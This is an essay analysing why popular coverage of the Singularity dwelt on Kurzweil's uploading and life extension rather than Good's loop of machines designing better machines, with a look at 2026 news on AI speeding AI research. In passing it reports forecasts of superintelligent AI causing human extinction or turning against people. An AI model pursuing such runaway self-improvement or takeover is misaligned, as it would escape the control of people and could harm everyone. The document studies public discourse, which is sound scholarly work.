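The clearest return of Good's meaning came in 2026, in news about the AI industry. Axios ran a story in September under the headline "AI pioneers warn of an intelligence explosion". Semafor's report on a survey of 25 AI experts used the term for something that might follow if machines took over AI research. When METR published its study of Anthropic in November, newspapers in India and Latin America reported how much faster the company's models were improving and how much of that was due to AI. These stories dealt with a laboratory's current work, while earlier popular accounts had described a date decades away. They also raised the question of how strong the feedback is, which the magazine pieces of 2007 to 2011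 had passed over. The examples are few and come from a year in which AI companies were talking about recursive self-improvement, so they don't show that most news coverage now explains the loop.

### Kurzweil in recent coverage

Profiles of Kurzweil have changed less. *Futurist Ray Kurzweil pulls out all the stops (and pills) to live* (2008), in *Wired*, introduced him as a 60-year-old who intended to be no more than 40 when the Singularity arrived. He was still talking about longevity at 76, at the 2024 South by Southwest festival. Adam Becker, a science writer and critic of such forecasts, reports Kurzweil's remarks there in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter of *More Everything Forever*.

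Kurzweil told the audience that people would soon reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year to a person's remaining life for every year that passes. He expected this by 2029 for anyone who was diligent about their health. After that, he said, people would gain more than a year each year and in effect grow younger. When asked whether anyone present would live for 500 years, he answered "Absolutely". Becker compares these forecasts with one from 2009, when Kurzweil claimed that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of 40 by 2024.

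Journalists keep bringing up longevity, but so does Kurzweil, who raises it unprompted in front of large audiences. Not all recent pieces start with it, though. The American radio programme Science Friday opened its interview about *The Singularity Is Nearer* by describing the singularity as the next stage of evolution for humans and machines, in line with the book's subtitle about merging with AI.

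The profile in *The New Republic* credits Good but gets the history wrong. It says that he was already thinking in 1965 about an intelligence explosion "that Kurzweil would later name the Singularity". The name came from Vinge, and Kurzweil used it for a different idea, which the profile treats as the same as Good's. Earlier, in 2009, the introduction in *New Scientist* left Good out and credited Kurzweil with the whole idea.

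## Do objections to uploading or life extension count against the intelligence explosion?

Most objections to uploading or life extension do not count against the intelligence explosion, because Good's loop could run without either. An objection does count if it also gives a reason to doubt that people can build a capable enough machine, or if it rules out one of the ways an explosion could begin.

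### What each claim requires

Supporters of uploading hope it will move a particular person into a computer. Chalmers describes a method that destroys the brain, in which technicians freeze it, analyse it layer by layer, record its neurons and their connections, and load the result into a simulation. A gentler method would use tiny devices that each learn to imitate one neuron and then replace it. Even with perfect technology, the person would survive only if the upload was conscious and was the same person.

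Life extension needs biology to yield. Medicine has to prevent or repair the damage of ageing in living tissue.

Good's argument depends on machines being able to design better machines, with returns large enough to keep the process going. The machines don't have to be conscious, and Chalmers makes this explicit by measuring intelligence entirely by what a system does. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a simulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers disagrees, but adds that a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way. In 1965 Good listed as open ethical problems whether a machine could feel pain and whether people should dismantle an ultraintelligent machine when it became obsolete, but his inference did not depend on the answers.

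| Requirement | Uploading that preserves a person | Life extension | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed measurement of one person's brain | yes | no | no |
| A machine with roughly human abilities | yes | no | yes, at least in designing machines |
| A conscious machine | yes | no | no |
| A result that counts as the same person | yes | no | no |
| Medical control of ageing | no | yes | no |
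| Machines that improve machines, with sufficient returns | no | no | yes |

Uploading and an intelligence explosion both need a machine that can do at least some of what human minds do, so an argument that such a machine is impossible would count against both. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that human thought goes beyond anything a computer can do. Chalmers replies that the explosion doesn't require a conventional computer. If the brain relies on unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers might build artificial systems that use them too.

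When Horgan asked Yudkowsky, in an interview for Scientific American, whether he might become a superintelligent cyborg, Yudkowsky asked why Horgan had added the cyborg. His reason was that the chance that two things both happen can't be higher than the chance of either one. Suppose someone gives an intelligence explosion a 30 per cent chance, and uploading a 20 per cent chance if an explosion happens. The chance of both is then 6 per cent. A proof that nobody can survive uploading would reduce the 6 per cent to zero but leave the 30 per cent unchanged.

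### Copying brains and copying people

One objection to uploading is that nobody understands the brain well enough to copy it. According to IEEE Spectrum, contributors who wrote about the brain in its 2008 issue agreed that science knows almost nothing about how the brain produces consciousness. The objection is strong, especially against uploading within the lifetime of people now alive. Chalmers takes uploading seriously, but he wrote in 2010 that no technology on the horizon could record the activity of individual neurons and their connections without damaging the brain.

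The objection is much weaker against Good's argument. Chalmers argues that since evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. He concedes that evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated for anyone to repeat. Yudkowsky compares AI to aircraft, which did not look like birds, but he thinks designers need some general idea of how intelligence works, as the builders of the first aeroplanes needed to know that a wing can push air down.

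Good's own plan was more vulnerable. He offered a theory of the brain in 1965 because he thought designers needed to understand more about "the human brain or human thought or both". Three years earlier, he had warned that clever programming might not be enough and that the machine might need a structure like the brain's. If the brain had remained poorly understood and no other approach had worked, nobody could have built the first ultraintelligent machine.

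But Good did not expect the designers to understand everything. He thought an artificial neural network could learn much of the meaning of words by itself, so its builders might not need a detailed theory of meaning. He had also suggested that people tend to credit a machine with "judgement" when its designers don't fully understand the logic of its decisions. Developers now train large neural networks without a detailed map of the brain and without being able to read what the networks have learned, so ignorance of the brain has been less of an obstacle than it might have been.

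Another objection is that a copy of you is not you. Chalmers imagines a scanner that copies Dave's brain without harming it, leaving two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It seems natural that BioDave is still Dave and keeps his friends and possessions. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. On this view, a person who chooses destructive uploading dies and leaves behind a digital twin.

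Chalmers also gives an argument for the opposite conclusion. Suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. No single replacement seems enough to end his life, yet after 100 months his brain is entirely artificial. He would probably also stay conscious. If his experience faded, he would keep saying that nothing had changed while losing most of his inner life, which Chalmers finds hard to believe. Chalmers is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading but unsure about destructive uploading.

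Other philosophers are divided too. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, 38 per cent leaned towards the view that a person would survive a teleporter that rebuilt the body from new matter, and 31 per cent leaned towards the view that the person would die. The objection to uploading is therefore serious and unresolved.

Whether an upload is the same person as the original has no bearing on Good's argument. If Dave is an engineer, his family will care very much whether his upload, DigiDave, is really Dave, but DigiDave's designs will be equally good either way. The same is true if DigiDave is not conscious, provided that he behaves as Dave would. The questions are separate enough that Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, could reprint his discussion of survival without the argument for an intelligence explosion.

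An objection to uploading counts against the intelligence explosion if it shows that no one can build a working emulation. A team of emulated engineers running 100 times as fast as living ones would do ten years' thinking in about five weeks, which could greatly shorten the search for something more intelligent than a person. Ruling out emulations would make an explosion somewhat less likely, though machine learning and other possible routes would remain. An objection that showed only that the emulated engineers were not the people whose brains had been scanned would not rule out any of these routes.

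### Curves and motives

In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), a blog post about Kurzweil's book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a common complaint about Kurzweil's curves. He argued that progress seemed to have slowed in some fields, such as transport and energy, while Kurzweil saw exponential progress everywhere. Aaronson did not object to Kurzweil's hopes, and wrote that he would probably hesitate for about five seconds before pressing a button that would end loneliness, disease and death.

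This complaint counts against accelerating change and any date that depends on it, but not against the loop, and people who expect an intelligence explosion often agree with it. Chalmers thought hardware trends were a poor guide because the hard part of AI was software. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, but still argued that an explosion would probably follow it. Yudkowsky told Horgan that nobody can use Moore's law to predict when AI will arrive, and he accepted that productivity in developed countries had stagnated. Slower progress matters to Good's argument only if it shows that research is running into diminishing returns, which is Thorstad's objection.

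Aaronson also guessed that human-level AI would take many more centuries or even millennia, but this concerns when the first machine will arrive, not what it will do. Yudkowsky answered in the comments that Aaronson was confusing his ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far away. He wrote that powered flight still looked fifty years off or impossible when it was five years off. The reply is fair, but as Yudkowsky accepted, the same ignorance is no reason to expect AI soon. Recent progress makes a wait of millennia look very unlikely.

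Aaronson had real trouble with only one idea, that future AIs would be as far beyond human understanding as people are beyond that of dogs. Above a fairly low threshold, any computer can simulate any other, only more slowly. He concluded that people could in principle follow the history of a world of fast machines in extreme slow motion. This is an objection to the event horizon thesis, but it isn't decisive, because following that history might take more time and memory than any person has. Even if people could understand Good's machines afterwards, the machines could improve one another just as quickly.

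Critics also attribute belief in the Singularity to a fear of death. The IEEE Spectrum essay begins with the human yearning to escape death and notes that the predicted breakthroughs always come soon enough to save the people predicting them. Horgan has called the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy. When he asked Yudkowsky why this was wrong, Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was trying to forecast facts by psychoanalysing people. Some people will want to escape from reality whether or not a self-improving AI would take off, so their wish to escape is little evidence either way.

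Motives matter when readers have to rely on a forecaster's judgement. Kurzweil had to decide which trends to plot and how much computing power would count as a Singularity, and he badly wanted the answer to fall within his lifetime. That is a good reason to check his timetable, but it doesn't show that the timetable is wrong. The charge of wishful thinking fits the other authors less well. Good came to expect that the machines would cause human extinction. Yudkowsky would like to live for a very long time, but he expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone.

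### Critics and their targets

Some critics have treated uploading and superintelligent AI separately. The science fiction writer Charles Stross did so in "Three arguments against the singularity", a June 2011 essay reproduced on CodeProject. He thought uploading was not obviously impossible, but expected it to cause a religious war and suspected that simulating the body would be harder than simulating the mind. He argued that superintelligent AI would have to develop from human-equivalent AI, but that people want useful machines without moods and plans of their own. He also argued that switching off conscious software might be murder, so society might restrict the research.

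Stross's objection is at least about machine intelligence, but it applies mainly to machines that resemble people. A program could be excellent at designing other programs without having moods or wanting anything for itself. A brief exchange in the comments bears more directly on Good's argument than the essay does. One reader pointed out that Stross had considered only AI built on a human template. The reader also suspected that it would be very hard for any AI to improve itself quickly without breaking something, and Stross agreed.

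The IEEE Spectrum essay "Waiting for the Rapture" is mostly about living forever. It accuses believers of "take-my-word-for-it extrapolations" and a poor grasp of neuroscience, physiology and philosophy, and says that the most impressive of them usually made their names in other fields. It dismisses Kurzweil's claim that some people now alive will live indefinitely by saying "we all know it's wrong", which is not an argument. It makes a better point about timing. A conscious computer 400 years from now wouldn't help somebody who is afraid of dying, so believers need one within about 25 years, and the essay argues that this timeline greatly underestimates the brain's intricacy.

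Yet the essay also accepts that the brain is a kind of computer and that machines will eventually reproduce everything it does, including consciousness. Good's argument requires less than this. The essay describes superintelligent machines producing smarter successors and gives no reason why they could not. A reader could accept all its arguments against immortality and still expect an intelligence explosion, though later than Kurzweil did.

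When Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, he mistakenly treated him as a disciple of Kurzweil. In the later written interview, he asked how Yudkowsky's views differed from Kurzweil's, and Yudkowsky listed eleven points. One was that merging with machines was an unlikely route to the first superhuman minds. He said that a century after the first cars, engineers could barely begin to fit a horse with a robotic exoskeleton, and a real car would still be faster. The only threshold he cared about was the point where AI software becomes capable of strong self-improvement, and he said no graph could show how near it was.

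The AI researcher who responded to the Singularity Institute's summary by criticizing Kurzweil's curves was also criticizing a claim the summary didn't make. A potential supporter had sent the researcher the summary to ask whether the institute was serious. The summary did not mention accelerating change, and the institute's researchers mostly took no position on Moore's law. The story comes from the 2012 post that asked for new names, which doesn't identify the researcher or quote the critique, so it is weak evidence of how often critics made this mistake.

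### The version the public had heard

These critics have a good defence, because they answered the claims most people had heard. IEEE Spectrum said it was attacking the "life-everlasting version" and acknowledged that other versions existed. Kurzweil was the leading spokesman for that version, with a recent book and a film on the way. Readers also associated the singularity with him, even when they noticed the part about superintelligence. When the magazine's issue came out, the blog Kottke described it as devoted to "Kurzweil's idea of a singularity", which it summarized as computers smarter than people setting off a cascade of changes.

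Three years later, Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) introduced Stross's essay by defining the Singularity as a break with history caused by tying human intelligence and consciousness to machines. This definition is close to Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines, although Stross's first target was an AI that improves itself. Horgan explicitly targeted Kurzweil in a 2009 essay called "Science Cult". In a passage quoted in a *Scientific American* article, he worries that so many smart people take "Kurzweil's sci-fi fantasies" seriously.

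A critic who writes for the public has good reason to start with what the public believes. Someone who hopes to live until nanobots can repair their cells needs to know whether biologists find this plausible, and a discussion of returns on cognitive reinvestment would not help. Critics go wrong only when they treat an answer to one such question as a refutation of everything called the Singularity, as IEEE Spectrum did when it made conscious machines central to every version.

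The defence is weaker for Horgan's interview, since Yudkowsky had already published his disagreements with Kurzweil, and weakest for the AI researcher, who had been sent the institute's own summary. One supporter suggested that the researcher might have skimmed the summary and mistaken its opening claim, that AI beyond a certain level would "snowball", for one of Kurzweil's curves. Another doubted that explaining the difference would have helped, because someone who already thought the curves were foolish could see an argument about which Singularity was the right one as a quarrel among believers.

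## Why do popular writers turn to uploading and life extension instead?

Popular writers probably gave uploading and life extension so much space mainly because they learned about the Singularity from Kurzweil, who hoped for both and talked about them constantly. Readers' interest in their own survival probably also contributed. Other explanations, such as the ambiguity of the word "Singularity", religious habits of thought and the difficulty of picturing an intelligence explosion, each fit some cases.

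Long accounts usually described the loop of machines designing better machines but gave it little room, and short descriptions often left it out. There seems to be no published count of how often press stories about the Singularity cover the loop, uploading or life extension. Explanations for this therefore rest on individual cases, on scholars' readings of popular books, and on complaints from Yudkowsky and his institute's supporters, who wanted the public to hear their thesis rather than Kurzweil's.

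### Following Kurzweil

The institute's supporters blamed Kurzweil's fame for what the public understood by "Singularity". Geraci (2010), a scholar of religion outside their circle, describes this fame in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*. He calls Kurzweil a "media sensation" and lists some of the coverage. *Rolling Stone* profiled Kurzweil in February 2009. The writer did not share Kurzweil's views and quoted several opponents, but the *Chicago Tribune* soon quoted the profile, so Kurzweil's ideas reached still more readers. The *New York Times* discussed him favourably, and *Scientific American* and the *Christian Science Monitor* printed his articles. The Tribeca Film Festival chose a film about his life as one of 24 from more than 2,200 entries.

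IEEE Spectrum suggests that editors were willing to print stories about uploading because people with impressive achievements believe in it, so editors do not lose self-respect as they would by printing a story about UFOs. Kurzweil is a good example. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he holds dozens of patents and invented early text-recognition software and devices for blind people. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, and Deep Blue did so in 1997.

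If writers followed their sources, accounts based on Kurzweil should dwell on long life and accounts based on other people should not. The six accounts compared earlier fit this pattern. The four that drew on Kurzweil all discuss both uploading and life extension, while Bailey's report and Barrat's chapter on Good contain little or nothing about either. If the two exceptions were chosen at random, the probability of getting these two would be 1 in 15. This figure makes the pattern look stronger than it is, because Bailey's article was included in the comparison for being unusual.

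Two American reports from early 2011 provide a better comparison. NPR's reporter interviewed Yudkowsky and others from the Singularity Institute and produced a story about danger. A month later, *Time* relied on Kurzweil and de Grey and produced one about immortality. The choice of sources can explain why the stories differed. The word "Singularity", the country's religious background and the audience's fear of death are weaker explanations, because both reports used the word and addressed a general American audience. However, NPR may have wanted a story about danger from the start and chosen the institute for that reason.

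This explanation accounts better for why popular writers emphasize uploading and life extension than for why some omit the loop. Kurzweil argued for the loop in his book, and Lyons, who relied on him for the *Newsweek* profile, described it three times. *New Scientist* introduced Kurzweil without mentioning the loop, even though he was its source and had discussed it at length.

### One word for several ideas

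Yudkowsky also blamed the word "Singularity". In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he complained that people mixed three theses into one. Some of his readers expected the problem to get worse, and one predicted that the word would become a "connotational dumping ground" for every exciting forecast about the future, with Kurzweil's at the centre.

Scholars with no stake in the institute's reputation also conflated the ideas. Geraci uses the term "Apocalyptic AI" for popular science that promises immortality through uploading, and he treats the Singularity issue of IEEE Spectrum as proof that the movement was growing. He classes the contributions by Vinge and Hanson as essays "advancing faith in the Singularity". But IEEE Spectrum describes Hanson's article as being about how capitalism and technology might drive each other towards a very strange society, and Vinge's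 main concern was superhuman intelligence. Geraci cites Moore's law and Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns to explain why machine intelligence is supposed to rise so fast, rather than machines that design better machines.

Advocates also helped mix the intelligence explosion with accelerating change. *Software Immortals*, Proudfoot's (2012) chapter in the collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, quotes Bostrom's 2003 forecast that, if Moore's law continued to hold, machines might think more than a hundred times as fast as people within fourteen years of reaching the human level. That is seven doublings at two years each, or a factor of 128. The forecast relies on accelerating change, so it is open to the objection that Yudkowsky had raised against Kurzweil's forecasts. A journalist who read Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence*, could have learned about accelerating change but not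 about machines that improve themselves.

The ambiguity of the word "Singularity" explains how one thesis could be mistaken for another, but not why the confusion usually favoured Kurzweil's version. If ambiguity were the only cause, readers of articles about longevity should have come away believing in Good's loop about as often as readers interested in AI came away believing in immortality. A clearer term did not always help, either. Beck put "intelligence explosion" in the title of his chapter and defined it well, yet he still presented uploading and life extension among its benefits.

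### Death and the reader

Popular writers described immortality first and the mechanism, a feedback loop between machines, later. The most natural explanation is probably that most readers would like to know whether they can avoid dying, whereas the feedback loop doesn't involve people.

Proudfoot offers a psychological explanation. According to terror management theory, people have a biological drive to survive but know that they will die, which could produce crippling fear. They protect themselves by believing in immortality and in powerful beings who guarantee their safety. Proudfoot suggests that the Singularity can serve as a new therapy for this fear, with AI and neuroscience in place of revelation. She adds that this does not show the hypothesis to be false.

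Her suggestion is about why people believe in the Singularity, so it doesn't directly explain what journalists chose to write about. Lyons, Horgan and IEEE Spectrum's editors took no comfort in Kurzweil's promises but still put immortality at the centre of their accounts. An explanation that includes them has to be about what interests readers, whether or not the writer believes it.

A broader survey helps here. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, examined 300 works, both fiction and non-fiction, and sorted what they imagined AI might bring into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

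| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| much longer lives | losing one's identity |
| a life free of work | becoming redundant |
| having one's desires fulfilled | people no longer needing one another |
| power over others | machines turning against people |

All eight are about what machines might do for people or to them. An intelligence explosion is instead a reason to expect that machines could become powerful enough to do these things, possibly soon. If writers choose their subjects by what matters to readers, they will lead with a promise or a threat and mention the loop when it supports one, as *Time* did in 2011. But the survey also includes unemployment and a machine uprising, which concern readers as directly as life extension does. An interest in personal stakes can therefore explain why writers played down the loop, but it cannot explain by itself why they chose life extension over the other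 seven subjects.

Adam Becker's 2025 chapter on Kurzweil, "Machines of Loving Grace," is a useful test because Becker clearly understood Good's argument. The chapter quotes both Good's opening sentence and the final proviso, which Barrat said writers almost always leave out. It also explains the loop with an example in which the first machine does sixty years of human design work in a year or less.

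Yet the chapter opens with Kurzweil's father, who died of a heart attack in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. Kurzweil keeps 50 boxes of his father's letters, bills and music. He expects an AI to combine them with DNA from the grave and memories that nanobots will collect from his own brain, creating a program he can talk to as he would to his father. Becker reports that this death first led Kurzweil to explore what future technology might do. The story therefore belongs in a chapter about Kurzweil, but it also makes a far better opening than an explanation of doubling times, even for a writer who knows the argument and intends to explain it.

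Novelists had a similar reason to prefer uploading. An uploaded person can be a victim, a suspect or a slave, and a reader can care about what happens to them. Geraci points out that Cory Doctorow built a murder mystery around uploading, and that some machines in Charles Stross's fiction use uploaded human minds as currency. In *AI*, a chapter on mind uploading in fact and fiction, Cave (2020) finds that science fiction is particularly good at criticizing the technologists' promises, for example by raising the question of whether the copy would still be the same person.

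Writers can also explain the self-improvement loop through a person's story, as Barrat did with Good. But Barrat had to obtain Good's unpublished note and talk to his friends, while Kurzweil was available for interviews and happy to discuss his father.

### The rapture of the geeks

Many critics have compared the Singularity to the Rapture, the Christian belief that God will take believers up to heaven at the end of the age. IEEE Spectrum repeated the nickname "the rapture of the geeks". Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, wrote that books about the Singularity were as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture in evangelical bookshops. If writers and readers already had this story in mind, they would expect a promise of eternal life and look for one.

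Geraci (2008) has developed the comparison most fully. *Apocalyptic AI* identifies three elements in early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: people feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. Geraci finds all three in popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil. In these books, people today learn slowly, forget quickly and soon die, but technology will produce a virtual world where uploaded minds will live forever. Geraci thinks these authors use themes of salvation to give their books cultural authority, although almost all of them reject the God of Judaism and Christianity. Kurzweil wrote of a "spiritual quest" and the need for a new religion.

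Other scholars read the same authors in much the same way. In *Immanence for Transcendence*, DeLashmutt reads Moravec, Kurzweil and the physicist Frank Tipler as having faith that information technology will bring about a kingdom without death or decay. Proudfoot compares Bostrom's description of life after humanity with that of the twelfth-century rabbi Moses Maimonides. Both men promise bliss and say that nobody alive today can understand what it will be like. Moravec and Tipler replace God with machines powerful enough to reconstruct everybody who ever lived.

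This kind of story needs a machine powerful enough to save people, but it doesn't need to explain how the machine became powerful. A religious reading is therefore likely to keep superintelligence and immortality but drop the self-improvement loop. An interview published by Mind Matters (2019) shows how this can happen. The interviewer assumes that the Singularity includes a quest for immortality, and asks what in it corresponds to sin and to a Saviour. Mike Keas answers that sin becomes a programming error and salvation becomes a kind of digital life after death. Questions about salvation are unlikely to lead to a discussion of returns on cognitive reinvestment.

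However, accounts that frame the Singularity as a religion do not always leave out the loop. IEEE Spectrum's introduction calls the Singularity a "creed" and a "dogma" but still describes the loop. Bailey also explained the loop in an article that mentioned religious comparisons only as part of a wider subject.

Geraci's evidence that these ideas were popular is also stronger than his evidence for why. In a survey he promoted through robotics websites, 30 per cent of enthusiasts had read at least one book of this kind. More than 1,200 people applied for 40 places on Singularity University's first graduate programme. Religious habits of thought might have drawn people to Kurzweil, but so might an ordinary wish not to die or the hope of finding a good business idea.

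Japan could provide a better test. Geraci argues that Shinto and Buddhism allow machines a place in the sacred world without any need to escape the body. In Shinto, sacred power can be present in natural and manufactured objects, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood. If the Christian story of salvation makes Western writers dwell on uploading, Japanese accounts of the Singularity should dwell on it less. But Geraci's examples, which include factory ceremonies for new machines, describe how Japanese people have welcomed robots and do not show how Japanese journalists cover the Singularity. If those journalists wrote about uploading just as much, Kurzweil's fame or the fear of death would be a better explanation than religion.

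### A loop that nobody had seen

People who expect an intelligence explosion often decline to describe what comes after it, as Good and Vinge both did. Vinge avoids describing it in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). *Machines of Loving Grace* explains that the characters are in suspended animation when the event happens and wake in the far future to find that civilization has vanished, probably because of a Singularity. In a 2012 lecture, Vinge said that stories set after the Singularity were hard to write because ordinary people could not understand much of what superhuman characters were doing.

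The difficulty of depicting an intelligence explosion does not really explain why magazine writers chose immortality. It does make their preference for pills and frozen bodies unsurprising, since even a novelist who spent decades on the idea had to avoid depicting it directly. But life as an upload is just as hard to imagine. Proudfoot notes that Bostrom calls it "beyond imagination", and she complains that such promises have little content. The loop is also easy to explain, as Lyons and IEEE Spectrum each did in a sentence or two.

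Journalists could describe the 200 pills Kurzweil took each day, or mice that had recovered from some of the damage of ageing, but they could not visit a laboratory where machines were taking over the design of AI. In *The Slowdown Hypothesis*, published in the same collection as Proudfoot's chapter, Plebe and Perconti (2012) asked how many artificial systems could design algorithms, even at an early stage, and answered "Not one." They pointed out that programs for generating code only helped human programmers to write it. Their answer was an overstatement if they meant that no program had ever found a new method.

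Fiction had already supplied pictures of what dangerous machines might do. IEEE Spectrum mentions the many stories in which people become the prey of intelligent machines, and NPR began its 2011 report with HAL 9000. *Orga is not Mecha* (Heffernan, 2023) argues that the idea of AI as a threat to human existence originated in fiction. A writer who found the loop too abstract could therefore turn to either killer robots or eternal life for a vivid subject, so the difficulty of picturing an explosion doesn't explain a preference for eternal life.

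### What the advocates hoped for

Journalists may have written about uploading and life extension because the people they covered hoped for both. To that extent, their coverage was accurate, and they weren't substituting these topics for the intelligence explosion.

There is good evidence that the hope of escaping death draws writers to these subjects. Proudfoot quotes Moravec's prediction of "wholesale resurrection" by superintelligent archaeologists, and Bostrom's view that any death before the end of the universe comes too soon if the person's life is good. Geraci reports that Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky helped to direct transhumanist organizations, which promote using technology to overcome human limits, including limits on lifespan. Even the Singularity Institute once argued on its website that reaching the Singularity a few years sooner would save "millions of people who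 would have otherwise died". On the same page, it supported work on self-improving AI and on connecting brains to computers. One supporter later explained that the institute had used "Singularity" there to mean a good outcome, and had since taught people to think about bad ones.

The institute's supporters were therefore only partly justified in criticizing the press. When the institute was promoting the Singularity as a way to save lives, a reporter who mentioned longer lives was not distorting its message. Advocates commonly hoped for long life, or at least life beyond present human limits, though they differed over the details. Geraci notes that the engineer Kevin Warwick expected people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies, and that the AI author David Levy did not say clearly whether people would upload their minds.

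Accurate reporting only partly explains the focus on uploading and life extension. Kurzweil does want to live forever, but *New Scientist* and Horgan treated that hope as the meaning of "Singularity".

The two explanations based on what sources said can also be distinguished. If advocates in general talked mostly about long life, it would not have mattered much which of them a journalist interviewed. The contrast between NPR and *Time* suggests that it did matter, so Kurzweil's prominence added more emphasis on long life than a fair sample of advocates would have produced.

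### The test of later coverage

Most of these explanations fit coverage from 2007 to 2013 because people devised them to explain it. An explanation is more credible if it would also have led us to expect the turn to danger from about 2013 and the return of the intelligence explosion in the news of 2026.

| Explanation | Would it predict the turn from immortality to danger? | Would it predict the intelligence explosion in the news of 2026? |
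|---|---|---|
| Writers follow prominent sources | yes, once those sources were warning of danger | yes, once AI companies discussed the loop |
| The word is ambiguous | no, because it doesn't favour either subject | partly, since "intelligence explosion" is less ambiguous |
| Readers care about their own lives | yes, because extinction would affect them | only weakly |
| The religious frame needs eternal life | no | no |
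| The explosion is hard to picture | no, because it was still hard to picture in 2014 | yes, once AI was visibly helping to build AI |
| Writers report what advocates hope for or fear | yes, but earlier than it happened | yes |

The importance of sources is the best explanation, especially in IEEE Spectrum's version, in which a respectable source makes an odd idea safe to print. Yudkowsky had been writing about dangerous AI since the early 2000s, and Good since 1959. If journalists had simply reported what advocates were saying, the danger should have become a major subject much sooner. It became one after Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published a book about it with a university press. In 2026 the sources were companies with well-known products and an outside organization that had studied one of them. Reporters had numbers to report and did not have to rely on a forecaster's word.

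The personal stakes explain the years in between. Readers who want to live forever also want to avoid dying in a catastrophe, and either story can be told without the loop. NPR's 2025 report on people who fear superintelligence told the catastrophe story without it. But terror management theory, at least in the simple form that Proudfoot uses, has trouble explaining the shift from immortality to catastrophe. A story in which everyone dies offers neither immortality nor a powerful protector, so it should do little to ease the fear of death. A different theory is that fear may sell as well as comfort does.

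The religious explanation is weakest if eternal life is supposed to be essential to the story. A 2025 NPR headline said that the "superintelligence apocalypse" was near, so the religious language had outlasted the promise of heaven. Scholars of religion noticed the darker side too. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, by Geraci and Robinson, presents a collection that includes an essay by Beth Singler on both hope and despair. If an apocalypse can end in either salvation or extinction, the comparison with religion cannot explain why earlier writers chose salvation.

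Critics who treat the AI industry as a quasi-religious movement still discuss immortality. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, describes a dream of using technology to extend the body's life and free the mind from the body, and traces it to Moravec, Kurzweil and their successors. Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* describes people who expect AIs to become like gods and hope to join them by uploading their minds. These critics are interested in what the industry's leaders believe, which gives them a reason to write about uploading even when most of the news is about something else.

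The news of 2026 also has a simpler explanation, which none of the six includes. AI companies had begun to use their own systems for much of the work of building new ones, and said so publicly. The feedback loop had been background material for a profile of Kurzweil when it was only an argument, and it became news once a company's machines were speeding up its research. This explanation is closest to the idea that journalists had lacked an example, but it does not explain why they chose immortality in the meantime.

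Hindsight weakens all these judgements, because anyone who asks what an explanation would have predicted already knows what happened. The sources, the vocabulary and the technology also changed at about the same time, so it is impossible to separate their effects using only a few stories. A study of several hundred articles could do better if it recorded each one's date, main source, subject and treatment of the loop. If articles that relied on Kurzweil still focused on long life after 2014, while others from the same months did not, the choice of source would be the likely cause. If both kinds changed together, the cause would more likely be something that affected all journalists, such as readers' interests or the progress of AI.
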